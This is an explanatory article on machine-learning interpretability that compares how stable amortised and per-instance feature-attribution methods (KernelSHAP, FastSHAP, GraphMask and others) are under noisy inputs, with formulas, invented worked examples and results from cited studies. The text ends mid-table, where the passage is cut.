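# Amortised and per-instance explanation methods: which are more stable when single inputs are noisy?

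## What are per-instance and amortised explanations, and what kinds of noise affect them?

An explanation method in machine learning identifies which parts of an input a trained model's prediction depended on. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions to the people affected, and engineers use them to find faults in a model. Many methods query the model on altered versions of a single input to compute a per-instance explanation, which holds for that input alone. An amortised explainer is instead a second neural network, trained on many inputs to explain a new one in a single pass. Real inputs contain noise, such as a mistyped word, a slightly wrong sensor reading or a spurious link in a social network, and an explanation that changes a lot when the input has hardly changed is hard to rely on. It is therefore useful to know whether sharing one network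 across inputs makes explanations steadier, and whether steadier explanations are also more accurate.

A sentiment classifier might be a model that reads restaurant reviews and outputs the probability that each one is negative. It might give 0.94 to "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" and 0.50 to an empty review. The table shows two explanations of the 0.94 prediction, with invented numbers.

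| | The | soup | was | cold | and | the | waiter | ignored | us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Mask | drop | drop | drop | keep | drop | drop | drop | keep | drop |

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. The scores here add up to 0.44, the gap between 0.94 and 0.50. Most of the methods that Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* aim for scores that add up this way. A mask is coarser, with only a keep-or-drop decision for each word. Many methods let mask entries take values between 0 and 1 while searching for a good mask, because a gradient-based optimiser needs to move in small steps.

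### Removing features, and the Shapley value

One way to find such scores is to remove words and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that work this way. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures (such as the predicted probability or the error), and how it summarises the results as an explanation.

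Most models accept only complete inputs, so removing a feature requires a rule for replacing it. For text, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, replace each dropped word with a padding token. For a table, one can fill the empty column with a fixed baseline value, or average the prediction over values drawn from the data, with or without conditioning on the remaining columns. The choice can change the scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. If the data code "male" as 0, a man's gender receives a score of 0. If they code it as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, it receives −10, even though the two models make identical predictions.

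Once there is a rule for removal, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, turns these outputs into one score per feature. Chen and colleagues explain it through a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group of the others. For a model with $d$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

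$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The binomial coefficient averages these changes over all groups of the same size, and the factor $1/d$ then averages over the sizes.

With two features the sum is short enough to do by hand. Let the review be "not good", and let the classifier give these (again invented) probabilities that it is negative:

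| Words present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.60 |
| "good" | 0.10 |
| both | 0.90 |

Each word can join either the empty review or the other word, and both cases have a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.60-0.50)+(0.90-0.10)\big]=0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.10-0.50)+(0.90-0.60)\big]=-0.05$$

The two values add up to 0.40, the prediction for the full input minus the prediction for the empty one. The score of "good" is close to zero even though the word strongly affects the model's output. "Good" lowers the probability by 0.40 on its own and raises it by 0.30 after "not", so the two effects nearly cancel when averaged.

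Each additional word doubles the number of subsets, and twenty words have more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact computation at about twenty words, so longer inputs need an estimate.

A Shapley value is equivalently the average change a feature makes to the model's output when features are added in random order, and permutation sampling estimates this average. It shuffles the words of a review, starts from an empty review, restores the words one at a time in the shuffled order and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for $M$ orderings and averages the changes for each word. The estimate is correct on average and its variance is proportional to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings. Each ordering of a 100-word review takes about 100 runs of the model.

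KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the scores at once by regression. It draws random masks, runs the model on each masked input, and looks for scores such that adding up those of the kept words predicts the model's output:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

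The scores must also add up to the full prediction minus the empty one. The weight $\pi(S)$ favours subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In a ten-word review, a single word has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five words has a weight of about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. For "not good", the fit has only two subsets to match, with equal weights and targets of 0.10 and −0.40. Requiring the scores to add up to 0.40 raises each by 0.35, which gives the Shapley values of 0.45 and −0.05. In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the subsets. Yang and colleagues give 25, 200 and 2,000 as the usual sample sizes for text.

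### One explainer for all inputs

Both estimators start from scratch for every review, so ten thousand reviews need ten thousand separate computations, even if "cold" and "ignored" matter in much the same way in many of them. Amortisation shares computation across reviews. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term's use in optimisation to research on statistical inference, where a network learned to predict the solutions of problems that researchers had previously solved one by one.

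To put it formally, let $h(a;x)$ measure how poor a candidate explanation $a$ is for the input $x$. KernelSHAP's regression error is one such measure. A per-instance method solves

$$a^{*}(x)=\arg\min_{a}\,h(a;x)$$

again for each $x$. (Permutation sampling computes an average instead of minimising anything, but it too begins afresh each time.) An amortised explainer is a single function $g_\theta(x)$, usually a neural network, whose parameters $\theta$ are the same for every input. There are two ways to train it on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$.

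Training by regression needs precomputed explanations $a(x_j)$ to imitate, and minimises

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\|g_\theta(x_j)-a(x_j)\big\|^2 .$$

Yang and colleagues ran permutation sampling with 25 orderings on 25,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, then trained a language model to output the resulting score for each word. CXPlain, an explainer for tables and images, also learns by imitation.

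Training on the objective does without precomputed explanations. It puts the network's output straight into the measure $h$ and adds up over the dataset:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}h\big(g_\theta(x_j);x_j\big).$$

FastSHAP does this with KernelSHAP's regression error. A learned explainer can produce masks the same way. For example, the explainer in *Learning to Explain* (2018) learns to select the $k$ features that carry the most information about the model's output.

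Each loss has its weak points. Regression is of little use where the explanations to be imitated cost too much to compute, or where one input has several equally good explanations. It also punishes all errors of the same size alike, even when one of them does far more harm to the explanation as $h$ measures it. The objective loss avoids this, but it usually needs gradients of $h$, and Amos warns that it can get stuck in a local optimum. For Shapley values there is a further difficulty. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, prove that for well-behaved objectives

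$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\big(L_{\text{obj}}(\theta)-L_{\text{obj}}^{*}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{obj}}^{*}$ is the lowest value the objective loss can reach and $\alpha$ describes how sharply $h$ curves around its minimum. For Shapley values $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. With hundreds of features, then, an explainer can come close to the best objective value and the bound will still promise little about how close its scores are to the true ones.

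Amos remarks that the objective loss reduces to the per-instance method when the dataset is a single input and the parameters $\theta$ are the explanation itself. Optimisation then changes only that explanation, whereas with a shared network each input also changes the explanations of all the others.

The practical advantage of amortisation is speed. The survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on a table of census data with 13 features. A sampling estimate of the Shapley values with 4,000 permutations took 0.99 seconds per row. CoRTX, a trained explainer, took 0.00015 seconds, but its error was about three times as large (0.007 against 0.0021). Chuang and colleagues attribute the general risk of lower accuracy to the explainer learning what explanations look like across the dataset rather than attending to the particular case. Training also takes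 time, which is recovered only with heavy use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports about four and a half hours on four graphics processors to train an explainer for one image classifier. The explainer made up for this training time after roughly 1,000 explanations when compared with a method that optimises each image separately, and after 14,000 and 19,000 when compared with two faster methods.

Yang and colleagues also try combining the two approaches. They start from the network's output and refine it with a few random orderings for the review being explained, which improves accuracy but makes the explanation depend on random draws again.

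### Graphs

Some of the direct comparisons between the two families use graph neural networks, which are models for data made up of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, and each layer of the network updates that list by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours. After three layers, a node's list depends on everything up to three edges away. The network uses the final lists to predict a property of a node or of the whole graph.

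Explaining such a model by its edges means treating them like the words of the review. Dropping an edge stops information from passing along it, and the explanation gives each edge a score or a keep-or-drop decision. For example, it might show that the model classed a molecule as toxic because of six particular bonds. GNNExplainer fits a mask to one graph at a time, while PGExplainer trains a shared network to produce the masks. Graphs vary in size and shape, which is awkward for explainers designed for images or tables of fixed dimensions. *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution* (2023) presents an amortised explainer designed to handle this variation.

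### Three kinds of noise

Researchers use "stability" to mean different things. Yang and colleagues call a method stable if two runs on the same review agree. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, call it stable if small changes to the input or the model change the explanation only a little. A method can be fully stable in one sense and unstable in the other, so it helps to separate the sources of change.

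Input noise is a small random change to the input itself. Suppose the customer types "not goood", and the classifier only partly recognises the misspelt word. It now gives 0.40 to "goood" alone and 0.70 to both words, while the other two outputs stay the same. The exact Shapley value of "not" falls from 0.45 to 0.20, and that of the misspelt word moves from −0.05 to 0. Because these values are exact, neither estimation nor random sampling caused the change. In their main analysis, Lin and colleagues also assume that the predictions with features removed are exact, and they ask whether the distance between the inputs $x$ and $x'$ limits the distance between their attributions $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(f,x')$, where $f$ is the model. Part of such a change can be appropriate, since the model did treat the misspelt review differently.

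Sampling noise is the variation between explanations of one unchanged input that comes from the method's own random draws. For example, if permutation sampling uses a single random ordering of "not good", "not" is equally likely to score 0.10 (if it comes first) or 0.80 (if it comes second). *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on a real credit dataset (SHAP is the general name for explanations of this kind based on Shapley values). A model refuses a loan with high confidence, and the explanation lists the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history instead. Much of the randomness in that study comes from the 100 rows of data that supply replacement values for removed features, so the choice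 of subsets is not the only source of sampling noise.

Training randomness affects only amortised explainers. Two explainers that started from different random parameters or saw different training data can explain the same review differently. Yang and colleagues trained their explainer five times on the same data with different seeds and compared how the versions ranked the words. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.76 on the restaurant reviews and 0.77 on a second dataset of sentence pairs. They describe this as high, though the versions still ranked some words differently. Hwang and colleagues vary the training seed of the credit model instead, so in their study the model being explained changes.

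Once trained, an amortised explainer is normally a fixed function that gives the same review the same scores every time, so it has no sampling noise. Yang and colleagues call their explainer's estimates stable for this reason, which is correct in their sense of the word. Per-instance methods can also be free of sampling noise. The hand calculation above uses no random draws, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, a simple model that passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed curve.

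An explainer that always returns the same explanation for the same input can still return a very different one when noise slightly alters that input. Neither training loss contains a term that compares $g_\theta(x)$ with $g_\theta(x')$ for a slightly altered $x'$. If a trained explainer is stable under input noise, that stability must arise indirectly, perhaps because, as Covert and colleagues observe in arguing for amortisation, similar inputs often have similar explanations for the network to learn from.

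## How is the stability of an explanation measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers test whether an explainer is stable under input noise by explaining an input and slightly altered copies of it, then measuring how much the explanations differ. The explainer's training loss does not include this comparison. Researchers disagree about how to express the difference and about which altered copies ought to have the same explanation.

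### Comparing the scores

Let $e(x)$ be the explanation that a method gives for the input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

One measure of stability is the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input, among inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the ratio is 3, some small change moves the explanation's scores three times as far as it moves the input. For categorical data, where a tiny change has no meaning, the maximum is over real test examples within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

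For most methods, the only way to find the maximum is to search for it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave their optimiser 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for SHAP and LIME, which are slower. (LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input and uses its coefficients as scores.) A search can miss the worst input, and a shorter search tends to miss it more often.

Sampling noise also affects the ratio. Suppose two runs of a random method on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.05. If the altered input is 0.01 away, the ratio is about 5 even when the input noise has no effect, and it is about 50 at a distance of 0.001. Measuring the effect of input noise alone requires fixing the random draws or averaging over many runs.

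A further problem is scale, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies $\hat L$ by ten. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

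where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. Percentages behave badly for scores near zero. In the "not goood" example, the score of "not" changed by 56%, while that of the misspelt word, which started at only −0.05, changed by 100%. The smaller score contributes more to the numerator.

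Both measures take a maximum, which can depend on a single unlucky pair of inputs. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, instead define astuteness, a probability:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\big[\,d(e(x),e(x'))\le\lambda\, d(x,x')\ \big|\ d(x,x')\le r\,\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random inputs from the data and $d$ is a distance. Suppose 97 of 100 close pairs have a ratio below 2 and the other three have a ratio of 40. The worst ratio is 40, but the astuteness for $\lambda=2$ is 0.97. Khan and colleagues use this measure to prove that smoother models allow more stable explanations.

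### Comparing the order

People often read only the top few features of an explanation, so many studies compare rankings instead of scores. For $n$ features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two explanations. It falls to −1 when the order is fully reversed. Yang and colleagues measure sampling noise by averaging it over all pairs of runs. They also count how many features two top-five or top-ten lists share. Dividing this count by $k$ gives the top-$k$ overlap. The Jaccard index, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, compares any two sets of features and so suits masks as well. The two numbers are not interchangeable: if two top-five lists share four features, the overlap is 0.80 and the Jaccard index is 0.67.

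Scores and rankings can give opposite verdicts on stability. In this invented example, a model predicts whether a bank will refuse a loan, and noise slightly alters two applicants' records.

| Feature | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Savings | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Loan amount | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Duration | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
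| Age | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For applicant A, the mean squared error between the two explanations is only 0.0008, but the ranking is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1 and the top-two lists don't overlap. For applicant B, the mean squared error is 0.0118, almost fifteen times as large, but the rank correlation and the top-two overlap are both 1. Yang and colleagues found that real text explanations can also have low squared error but unstable rankings.

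Neither kind of measure is right in both cases. A's original scores were so close together that their order meant little. B's scores doubled, which raised their total from 0.42 to 0.84. If the baseline probability of refusal is 0.10, the model's prediction rose from 0.52 to 0.94, so an unchanged explanation would have been wrong.

### The noisy digits of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that common methods could give unstable explanations even when the prediction stayed the same. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits, added Gaussian noise to an image, and compared the explanations. In the version in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the class probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations changed visibly, and those of LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. The table gives the ratios they report for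 an image of a 7.

| Method | Where the scores come from | Change in explanation ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | linear model fitted to altered copies | 6.23 |
| Occlusion | change in output when a patch is covered | 1.66 |
| Saliency | gradient of the output for each pixel | 1.45 |
| Gradient × input | gradient times pixel value | 1.36 |
| ε-LRP | output score passed back through the layers | 1.35 |
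| Integrated gradients | gradients averaged along a path from a baseline | 0.91 |
| Self-explaining network | coefficients the model itself uses to predict | 0.01 |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its use of large blocks of pixels, which a small change can add to or remove from the explanation. Sampling noise may also have contributed, because they gave LIME only 100 samples per explanation.

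The self-explaining network is their own design. One part of it outputs a coefficient for each of a few learned concepts, and the model adds up the concepts, weighted by these coefficients, to make its prediction. Its ratio of 0.01 is not directly comparable with the others because it is based on changes in concepts instead of pixels. The ratio is also not evidence for amortisation. A network trained on many inputs produces the coefficients, but that network is part of the model being explained, and its training loss penalises coefficients that do not match the model's local behaviour. On the digits, the strongest penalty they tried lowered accuracy from 99.11% to 98.7%.

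The other methods in the table are all per-instance, so the experiment showed that explanations can be unstable but didn't test whether a separate learned explainer would be more stable. The methods' ranking also depends on the setting. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* gives examples of worst-case pairs in which LIME had a ratio of 18.17 and SHAP 6.98 on Boston housing data, but LIME had 0.67 and SHAP 3.63 on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. The explained model and the way of choosing neighbours also differed between the two datasets. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that no single value is ideal, and use the numbers only to compare methods.

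### An explainer that ignores its input

An explainer that gives every loan applicant the same five scores is perfectly stable by every measure above. Its local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability are 0, its astuteness is 1, and its rankings never change. But it is useless, because its scores cannot show whether the model refused an applicant over low income or over a large loan.

This matters especially for amortised explainers. If an explainer ignores its input, it minimises regression loss by returning the average of the precomputed explanations. A network that has learned little beyond this average will look very stable under input noise because its output barely depends on the input.

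A stability score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, such as infidelity, from *On the Infidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity tests an explanation against a substantial change to the input, such as moving some features to a baseline value. The explanation implies a change in output, which is calculated by multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding up the products. Infidelity is the expected discrepancy between the implied change and the actual change in the model's output. If higher savings help one applicant and hurt another, a single score for savings cannot fit both, so the constant explainer does badly on infidelity.

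### Should the explanation change when the model's output does?

Applicant B's explanation changed because the prediction did. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the right response to such cases depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influenced it, including noise, while someone using the model to study the world wants the features that matter consistently and may need explanations steadier than the model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary wherever the model's behaviour does. They propose variants of their measure that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representations, or in its logits (the raw class scores it converts into probabilities), instead of by the change in the input.

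Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to how the altered copies are usually chosen. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the model misclassified about half of the copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%, although the copies remained similar to the original. Comparing explanations across such copies therefore partly measures how fragile the model is.

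They therefore count an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if it belongs to the set

$$S(x)=\big\{\tilde x:\ |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\big\},$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of inputs in this set. To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. One half of it generates images, while the other tries to tell them apart from copies of the original. Additional loss terms favour images that keep the same class and a similar logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

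Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on digits, photographs and X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained model for each (83.9% and 56.9% accurate on the photographs). An older measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples, ranked integrated gradients as the least robust method on the accurate photograph model but the fourth most robust on the inaccurate one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both models.

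They take this consistency as a sign that the measure captures the explanation method and not the model. But it could also arise because the formula does not rescale the scores, which gives a method that produces small numbers an advantage on both models. The similarity condition is also loose, since their example images allow a logit gap of 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 takes a class probability from 0.999 to about 0.87. Similar outputs also do not guarantee that the model processes the inputs in similar ways. Agarwal and colleagues give a toy example in which altered inputs keep their predicted class although the model's internal representations of some of them are very different.

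The same experiments show that a real method can also be stable but low in fidelity, though less extremely than the constant explainer. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input, was the most stable of seven methods in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. Kiourti and colleagues ranked it second for robustness but found that it had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing sets of pixels and correlating the sum of each set's scores with the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients was less robust than SmoothGrad but more faithful.

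### How far down a ranking is the order reliable?

Applicant A's case calls for a way to tell a meaningful reversal from a shuffle of near-ties. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer one for sampling noise. They explain the same input 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and rank the features by their average. For two features with score distributions $p$ and $q$, they compute

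$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which all of the top $k$ features are at least 0.9 apart from one another.

If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, a distance of 0.9 requires averages about $2.7\sigma$ apart. In the restaurant review, "cold" scored 0.21, "ignored" 0.18, "waiter" 0.03 and "soup" 0.02. Suppose these are averages over many runs and $\sigma$ is 0.01. Then "cold" and "ignored" are $3\sigma$ apart, "ignored" and "waiter" are $15\sigma$ apart, but "waiter" and "soup" are only $1\sigma$ apart. The order of the top three words is therefore reliable, and $k=3$.

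Conti and colleagues applied the method to four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as $k$-stable as LIME for every tested input in the customer churn data. In the heart disease data this held for 74% of inputs, while LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 36% (ties count in both figures). They also checked whether a group of features ranks clearly above the rest, whatever the order within the group. By this measure, a longer list can be more dependable than a shorter one. In the churn data, LIME's top six features formed such a group for about 60% of inputs, but its top four did so for only about 30%.

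A faithful explanation can have a low $k$ because the true importances may be close together. A high $k$ doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since, as Conti and colleagues point out, a method whose scores settle on arbitrary but distinct constants is perfectly stable by their measure. An amortised explainer with no sampling noise automatically gets the highest possible $k$, provided that no two of its scores are equal. Computing $k$ from explanations of 50 noisy copies of an input, instead of 50 runs on the same input, would be a more informative test of such an explainer.

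### Making a fair comparison

KernelSHAP and FastSHAP are a good pair for testing how amortisation affects stability, because they share an objective. In the test, both should explain the same trained model and replace removed features in the same way. In a comparison of FastSHAP with saliency maps, any difference in stability could come from the different meanings of their scores.

The scores also need a common scale. Dividing each explanation by its norm removes differences in size between methods, but it would also hide the change in applicant B's explanation, where every score doubled. Reporting a ranking measure and a score measure together is safer.

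Both explainers should receive the same noisy inputs, and the noise should be realistic. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, argue that explanations will look more robust under changes that resemble real data than under random changes, which can produce inputs unlike anything the model has learned from. If a measure takes a maximum, the search for that maximum must be equally thorough for both explainers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow gradients to find the worst inputs for their self-explaining model, a neural network, but had to probe LIME by trial and error. Such an uneven search can make a learned explainer look worse than a per-instance one.

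Compute is the hardest condition to match. KernelSHAP becomes more stable under sampling noise as it draws more subsets, so it has no single level of stability, while FastSHAP uses most of its compute in training, before the first explanation. Suppose training an explainer takes a million runs of the model. The same compute would give KernelSHAP 1,000 runs for each of 1,000 explanations, which is a sizeable sample, but only one run for each of a million explanations, which is almost useless.

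## Why can an explanation fitted to a single input overfit it?

When a method searches for a small mask using a single input, it can find one that keeps the model's prediction but doesn't reflect how the model reached it. This resembles overfitting in statistics, where a curve passes through every point of a small sample but misses the overall trend. This weakness is one reason to expect amortised explainers to be more stable.

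The simplest of these methods, erasure search, looks for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction:

$$\min_{S}\ |S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x),f(x_S)\big)\le\beta .$$

$S$ is the set of kept features, $x_S$ is the input with all other features removed, $D$ measures how much the model's output changes, and $\beta$ is the largest change the search allows.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that checks whether a sequence of digits has more 8s than 1s. Given 8, 3, 8, 1, the model counts two 8s and one 1 and answers yes. A faithful mask keeps those three digits. Erasure search keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also produce a yes. If the 1s outnumber the 8s, it keeps nothing, because an empty sequence also produces a no.

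De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. A feature is labelled irrelevant because removing it doesn't change the prediction, even though the model used it. The second 8 looks unnecessary only to someone who already knows the answer, because the model had to read the whole sequence to determine which digit was more common.

### From ties to noise

Erasure search has two equally good solutions for this sequence, since either 8 is enough, and a sequence with five 8s has five. The objective scores these solutions equally, so small incidental details of the input can determine which one the search returns.

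Suppose the digits are handwritten and the model outputs a probability of yes. That probability is 0.970 with only the first 8 present and 0.972 with only the second, so the search keeps the second. A little noise in the pixels swaps the two probabilities, and the search now keeps the first. The model still counts the same digits, but the two masks have nothing in common, so their Jaccard index is 0. As binary vectors, they are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. If the noise moved the input by 0.01, the ratio in the local Lipschitz estimate is about 141. The faithful mask, which keeps both 8s and the 1, doesn't change.

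This step from ties to noise is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't hold for every search. A search that always broke ties by choosing the leftmost digit would return the same 8 before and after the noise.

In principle, a single input can have a great many ties. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that one input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. Their definition is stricter than the one used in erasure search, because the kept features must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. For example, if a majority vote has 21 yes-or-no features and all are yes, any 11 of them settle the outcome, which gives 352,716 equally small sets. Bassan and colleagues also prove that only one minimal set works for every possible input, which in this vote is all 21 features. An amortised explainer doesn't return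 that set, because it produces a different mask for each input, so the uniqueness result doesn't show that a shared network removes the ties.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for ties in a real image classifier by dividing each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searching for minimal sets of patches that alone gave at least 90% of the original confidence. When the sets could not share any patches, their broadest search found only one set for 79% of the photographs and two to five for 18%. When two sets could share one patch, the figures were 59% and 31%. Many photographs, but not most, therefore have clearly different alternatives. The search could have missed some, and the count leaves out alternatives that share two or more patches. Switching between those would also change the explanation, though by less.

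### Learning the mask across a dataset

DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues' alternative to erasure search, trains a small gate network on many inputs to predict which parts of an input a text model does not need. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) applies the same idea to graphs in a method called GraphMask.

GraphMask first runs the explained model on the complete graph and records the numbers that describe each node at each layer. It also records the message that each edge carries. For the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ at layer $k$, the gate network $g_\pi$ then computes a decision $z$:

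$$z_{u,v}^{(k)}=g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)},h_v^{(k-1)},m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big),\qquad \tilde m_{u,v}^{(k)}=z_{u,v}^{(k)}\,m_{u,v}^{(k)}+\big(1-z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)}.$$

Here $h_u$ and $h_v$ describe the two nodes and $m$ is the message. If $z=1$, the message passes unchanged. If $z=0$, GraphMask replaces it with a baseline $b^{(k)}$, a single vector learned for each layer. Deleting the message instead could disrupt a model that relies on having a certain number of neighbours, even if the message contained nothing useful. GraphMask then runs the model again with the altered messages and compares the new output with the original.

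Training looks for gates that keep as little as possible without changing the output much:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{\pi,b}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\Big[K(x)+\lambda\Big(D\big(f(x),f(x_S)\big)-\beta\Big)\Big].$$

$K(x)$ is the number of messages kept for the input $x$, and $\mathcal D$ is the training set. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the output changes by more than $\beta$, giving more weight to preserving the prediction, and falls once the change is within $\beta$. Schlichtkrull and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.03 in all their experiments. During training, each gate takes a random value from 0 to 1, with nonzero probabilities of being exactly 0 and exactly 1. An edge's final score is the probability that its gate isn't 0.

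DiffMask uses almost the same objective for words or other tokens, but adds a gate network at every layer of the explained model. Each gate network scores whether to keep an input token, and DiffMask multiplies the scores up to a given layer. The product shows the depth at which the model has enough information to ignore the token.

Both methods also have a non-amortised version, which drops the gate network and optimises the gate values separately for each input. The objective stays the same, so the amortised and non-amortised versions can be compared closely.

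The digit example shows why a shared gate network might avoid hindsight bias. Suppose the gate for each digit depends only on that digit and on the question being asked. The two 8s then have identical gates, so the mask keeps both or neither, and dropping both would turn the yes into a no. This restriction on the network's input therefore protects the second 8. Training across the dataset protects the 1. Dropping it would not change the answer for this sequence, but the same rule applies to all sequences, and dropping the 1s where they are in the majority would turn a no into a yes.

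### Tests with a known answer

For most models, nobody knows exactly which parts of the input mattered, so both teams built tasks where this is known. Schlichtkrull and colleagues generated star-shaped graphs in which 6 to 12 coloured edges lead to a central node. Given two colours, the model had to predict whether the graph had more edges of the first than of the second, and it learned to do so without error. It must count every edge of both colours and can ignore the rest, so a faithful mask keeps exactly the edges it must count.

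The table compares the methods' masks with this correct answer. Precision is the percentage of kept edges that were relevant, recall is the percentage of relevant edges that the mask kept, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | How it explains a graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | searches for the smallest mask for each graph | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
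| GNNExplainer | fits a soft mask to each graph | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, non-amortised | fits gates to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | uses a shared network that adds noise to messages | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients for each graph, without a search | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | uses a shared gate network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

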